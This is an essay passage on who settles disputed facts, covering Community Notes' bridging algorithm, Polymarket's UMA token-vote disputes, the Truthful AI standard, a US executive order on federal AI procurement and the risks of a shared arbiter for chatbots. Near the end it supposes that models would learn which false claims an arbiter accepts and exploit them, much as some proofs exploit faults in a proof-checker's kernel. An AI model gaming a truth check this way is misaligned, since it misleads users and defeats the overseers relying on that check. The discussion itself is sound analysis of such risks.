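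In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. Under the old system, Meta showed posts to fewer people if an outside fact-checker rated them false. Now users write notes that add context to a post, other users rate the notes, and a note doesn't reduce the post's reach.

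Meta began with the open-source algorithm that the social network X uses for its Community Notes. The algorithm looks for notes that people with different outlooks both find helpful. It models the rating that user u gives to note n as

rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n),

where μ is an overall average and i(u) is how generous the user is. The product f(u) × f(n) is the part of the rating that comes from a shared outlook. What remains, i(n), is the note's helpfulness across outlooks, and X generally requires it to be at least about 0.40 before everyone can see the note.

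Suppose μ is 0.3, all users are equally generous, and f(u) is 1 for a group with 80% of the raters and −1 for the rest. The algorithm would treat two notes as follows, leaving out some corrections in the real system:

| | Rating from the larger group | Rating from the smaller group | Plain average | i(n) | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Note B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.3 | No |

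Note B would have won a plain vote. The algorithm therefore protects the smaller group from being outvoted, but it measures agreement, not truth. An accurate note can fail because one side dislikes it, as can a note that fairly describes the evidence on the minimum wage but pleases nobody.

The notes that do appear seem mostly accurate. In a 2024 study in *JAMA*, Allen, Desai and colleagues judged 97.5% of 205 sampled notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be entirely accurate. Coverage is a bigger problem. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that has often criticised X, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election for which users had proposed accurate notes. For 74% of the posts, X had not shown the notes to all users. In September 2025 Meta reported that it had published about 6% of the 15,000 notes its users had written.

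The speed of a correction also matters. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues found in 2025 that reposts fell by about 46% after X attached a note, but by only about 12% over a post's whole life, because much of the sharing had happened before the note appeared.

Notes also rely on the professional fact-checkers they are supposed to replace. Borenstein and colleagues (2025) found that notes on X cite fact-checkers up to five times as often as earlier research had suggested. If Meta's decision leaves fact-checkers with less money, volunteers will have fewer investigations to cite.

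### Settling bets by token vote

A fact-checker can decline to rate a claim, and a note can stay hidden, but a betting market has to pay somebody. On Polymarket, users buy "Yes" or "No" shares in a question, and a winning share pays one dollar. 404 Media describes the company as seeing itself as an "arbiter of truth". The programs that hold the money run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, so they need an oracle to supply the outcome from outside. Polymarket mostly uses one called UMA, which works roughly like this:

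1. Polymarket publishes a question with rules for settling it.
2. Someone proposes an outcome and deposits a bond. In March 2025 this was $750, according to CoinDesk (2025).
3. Others can dispute the proposal for a set period, usually between two hours and two days. If nobody does, it stands.
4. A first dispute can cancel the proposal and restart the process.
5. A further dispute can lead to a vote of people who hold UMA's digital tokens. They commit to their votes in secret and reveal them later, and votes count in proportion to tokens. Voters on the losing side pay a penalty.

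Disputes are rare. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals, about 1%. A Polymarket spokeswoman said that 0.2% of contracts go to a vote. The bond discourages careless proposals, and challengers have a reason to look for mistakes, so automation handles most questions.

When there is a vote, however, the penalty rewards agreement instead of truth. Suppose a voter gains r by voting with the majority and loses s by voting against it, and expects answer B to win with probability q. Voting for B rather than A raises the expected payoff by

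(2q − 1)(r + s),

which is positive whenever q is above one half. The voter's own opinion of the right answer isn't in the formula. The survey *SoK* (2025) points out that the system often works anyway, because the truth is the obvious answer for everyone to expect. Voters may abandon it if large holders visibly favour something else.

#### The mineral deal

In March 2025, people traded about $7 million in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Trump before April. No official agreement had been reached, but someone proposed "Yes" as the outcome, others disputed it, and the token holders voted "Yes". The price of a "Yes" share rose from 9 cents to a dollar between 24 and 25 March, so anyone who had bought at 9 cents got back about eleven times their money.

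Many users blamed a "whale", someone who holds a large number of tokens. Polymarket conceded that the result contradicted its own clarification of the rules but refused refunds because, in its view, the market had not failed. A foundation that oversees UMA has said it has never seen credible evidence of manipulation. The ruling alone can't show whether there was any, since honest voters who merely expected "Yes" to win would have voted the same way as a manipulator.

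Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) call the case a settlement failure in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*. They observe that when a token vote is final, the winning answer is correct by definition under the protocol's rules, so there is nothing independent to check it against.

#### The suit

Another market took bets on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. On 24 June he wore a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt to a NATO summit. The Defiant's *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet* reports that several major news outlets called this a suit. The rules required a photograph or video of him in a suit, and also referred to a "consensus of credible reporting". Voters could therefore judge the outfit themselves or go by how many outlets called it a suit. The rules did not define "suit", or specify how many outlets make a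 consensus.

Three proposals went to a vote, with the results that Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* records.

| Proposal | "No suit" or "no suit yet" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 25 June | 92.74% | 7.26% |
| 30 June | 94.00% | 6.00% |
| 4 July | 94.55% | 5.44% |

The Zelenskyy suit market settled as "No" on 8 July after $242 million in trades. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that UMA had ruled in May that a similar outfit was not a suit. That ruling gave voters a reason to decide the same way, regardless of what newspapers wrote.

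Some users again blamed whales. *SoK* found later that year that five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and 13 wallets more than 65%, enough to pass a decision. "No" won majorities above 90%, so it would probably have won even without the five largest wallets. But those majorities don't show that voters reached the same conclusion independently, because the penalty encourages small holders to follow large ones. A fairer vote still wouldn't have supplied the missing definition.

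#### Changes since 2025

A newer version of UMA's oracle can restrict who may propose an outcome, which should help with careless proposals. Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the disputes they studied arose because someone proposed an outcome too early. Polymarket also publishes clarifications of its rules. Nechepurenko counted 1,549, most of which came after the oracle opened a request but before anyone proposed an answer. These clarifications can prevent disputes, but they may also change the meaning of bets people have already made.

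Voting power is still concentrated. A 2026 *Wall Street Journal* analysis, republished by Mint as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes in most disputes. In nearly one in five disputes over the past year, at least one voter had money on the outcome. A voter known as Scout, who bets on disputes he helps to decide, defended the practice by saying that voters without a stake spend "five minutes max" on research. Voters with a stake plausibly do more research, but they also have a reason to ignore what it shows.

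Wording also still causes disputes. In June 2026, a $345 million market on peace with Iran stalled over whether an interim agreement met the requirement of a "permanent" peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).

In October 2026 Polymarket announced a new system that can take outcomes from UMA, Chainlink's data feeds and other sources. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) gives 2 November as the tentative date for moving new markets to it. A data feed works well for settling a bet on the price of bitcoin, but no feed reports whether a peace is permanent. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) proposes using language models as a middle layer between automatic feeds and human voters, while still leaving genuinely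 ambiguous questions to people.

Liu and colleagues instead propose requiring voters to put enough money at risk that manipulating a market would cost them more than they could gain. Anyone who thought a vote was wrong could post a bond and take the case to a trusted reviewer, who could fine the voters responsible and compensate users who had lost money. In simulations with past data, a reward of $120 or less attracted enough voters for 99% of the markets the protocol accepted, under its standard assumptions about the effort involved.

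This could have helped in the mineral case, where public evidence showed that no deal existed. The proof covers only markets with a well-defined outcome, so it is much less useful for the suit. It also depends on the reviewer being right, and users still need some way to judge the reviewer.

### Standards for truthful AI

The same difficulties affect proposals to make AI developers answerable for what their models state. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes that models should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that a contemporary AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. This standard doesn't require models to be right about everything. Whether a statement is negligent depends on the information the model had, what current systems can understand, and how much certainty the subject requires.

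Giving the Eiffel Tower's old height of 324 metres isn't a negligent error if the model's training data end in 2021 and it can't search the web. The same error probably is negligent if the model had just retrieved a page with the new height. A claim that is more likely true than false can also fail the standard if the model states it too confidently. The unqualified sentence about the minimum wage might therefore be unacceptable even if it is true.

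Evans and colleagues considered requiring models to be honest, meaning that they state only what they believe. But nobody has a reliable way to find out whether a model has beliefs or what they are. Rewarding a model for statements that are both honest and convenient could also train it to believe convenient falsehoods. Requiring truth instead avoids both problems, because evaluators compare the statement with the world.

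"Truthful AI" proposes certification bodies to test systems and adjudication bodies to examine individual statements when someone challenges them. It also warns that politicians could take control of such bodies for censorship or propaganda, or that a fixed procedure could make it harder to correct accepted errors. It therefore recommends rules that target only egregious untruths and leave models free to propose unconventional theories, and adjudicators who are not closely bound by precedent. That flexibility would have been useful in the suit case, but developers will find it harder to predict rulings if past decisions count for little.

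#### The American order

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires language models bought by federal agencies to be "truth-seeking". They must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. A second principle, ideological neutrality, prohibits developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

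The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, followed in December 2025 with guidance that requires agencies to write the two principles into their contracts for language models. Agencies must also obtain documents from the supplier, such as a description of the model and its acceptable uses, and users must have a way to report answers that break the rules. The guidance doesn't set a minimum accuracy score.

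The duty to acknowledge uncertainty is sensible, and a good answer about the minimum wage would meet it. The order is narrower than a law on what chatbots may say, because it covers only what the government buys. But it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, so the government has already ruled on a political dispute in a document about neutrality. Under the order, a supplier whose contract ends because of a violation may have to pay for removing the model. If officials have no agreed test of truth, the supplier's safest course is to anticipate their objections. The capture that Evans and colleagues worry about can therefore happen without anyone ordering a lie, as long as developers know who will judge them.

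### Whether to have an arbiter

The best argument for some kind of arbiter is that developers already decide what chatbots treat as true, usually in private. They hire people to rate answers, train models to judge answers based on those ratings, and choose which sources to trust. A chatbot may then repeat the same falsehood to millions of people in separate conversations that no journalist sees. A public body with published standards would at least give people harmed by a falsehood somewhere to complain, and it would hold competing developers to the same requirements.

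A shared arbiter would also spread its own mistakes. Suppose two chatbots are each wrong about 5% of claims, independently of each other. They will both be wrong about the same claim only 0.25% of the time, so a user who compares them will notice most errors. If both developers instead train their models to match an arbiter that is wrong about 2% of claims, each chatbot becomes more accurate, but they make the same errors, and comparing them no longer reveals any. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether anyone outside the system still checks for errors.

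Developers and their models would also learn which false claims the arbiter accepts, much as some proofs have exploited faults in Lean's kernel. A company could reword a false advertising claim until one version passed, and the arbiter's error rate on ordinary claims would not reflect this.

#### Narrow remits

An arbiter makes fewer disputed rulings if it accepts only questions with clear answers. Fact-checkers do best on such questions, and the standard of negligent falsehood is meant to limit rulings to them. A body with this remit could confirm that the CBO estimated a loss of 1.4 million jobs, but it would decline to rule on whether a minimum-wage rise "cost many jobs", although voters might care more about that. Someone must also decide which questions fall within the remit. Polymarket's questions are narrow by design, yet it still accepted the question about a suit.

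#### Several arbiters

As with proof checkers, several arbiters are much safer than one only if they don't tend to make the same mistakes. UMA has many voters, but its penalty for dissent discourages them from voting independently. X's algorithm is better in this respect because it looks for agreement between people who usually disagree, though both sides can still share a misconception.

If developers can choose who certifies them, competing arbiters may lower their standards to attract business. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could switch to a more generous one. Assigning arbiters to developers at random would reduce this problem.

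#### Published reasons

Lee and colleagues could separate real conflicts from differences in scale only because the fact-checkers had published articles along with their ratings. In the minimum wage dispute, a reader could see from an arbiter's reasons whether it had set a high threshold for "many", chosen Pennsylvania as the comparison or left out half the studies. The reader could then accept part of the ruling and reject the rest. UMA's voters discuss disputes on the messaging platform Discord, but they don't have to explain their votes, and most are anonymous. Reasons are a weaker safeguard against a biased arbiter, who can write plausible ones for a decision made on other grounds, although inconsistent reasons in similar cases may reveal the bias.

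#### Appeals

An appeal is useful only if the second decision doesn't simply repeat the first. The suit market had three votes, but the same kind of voters, with the same incentives, decided each one, and the share for "Yes" never reached 8%. Liu and colleagues' outside reviewer would provide a real appeal, as would a court, which is slower and more expensive but can examine whether the voters had money at stake.

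Every series of appeals has to end somewhere, and whoever decides last has no further judge to confirm the ruling, which is the problem Sextus raised. A prediction market needs a final ruling anyway because it has to pay out. A chatbot can leave a dispute open. It can report that economists disagree about the minimum wage, explain why, and change its answer when someone publishes better evidence.
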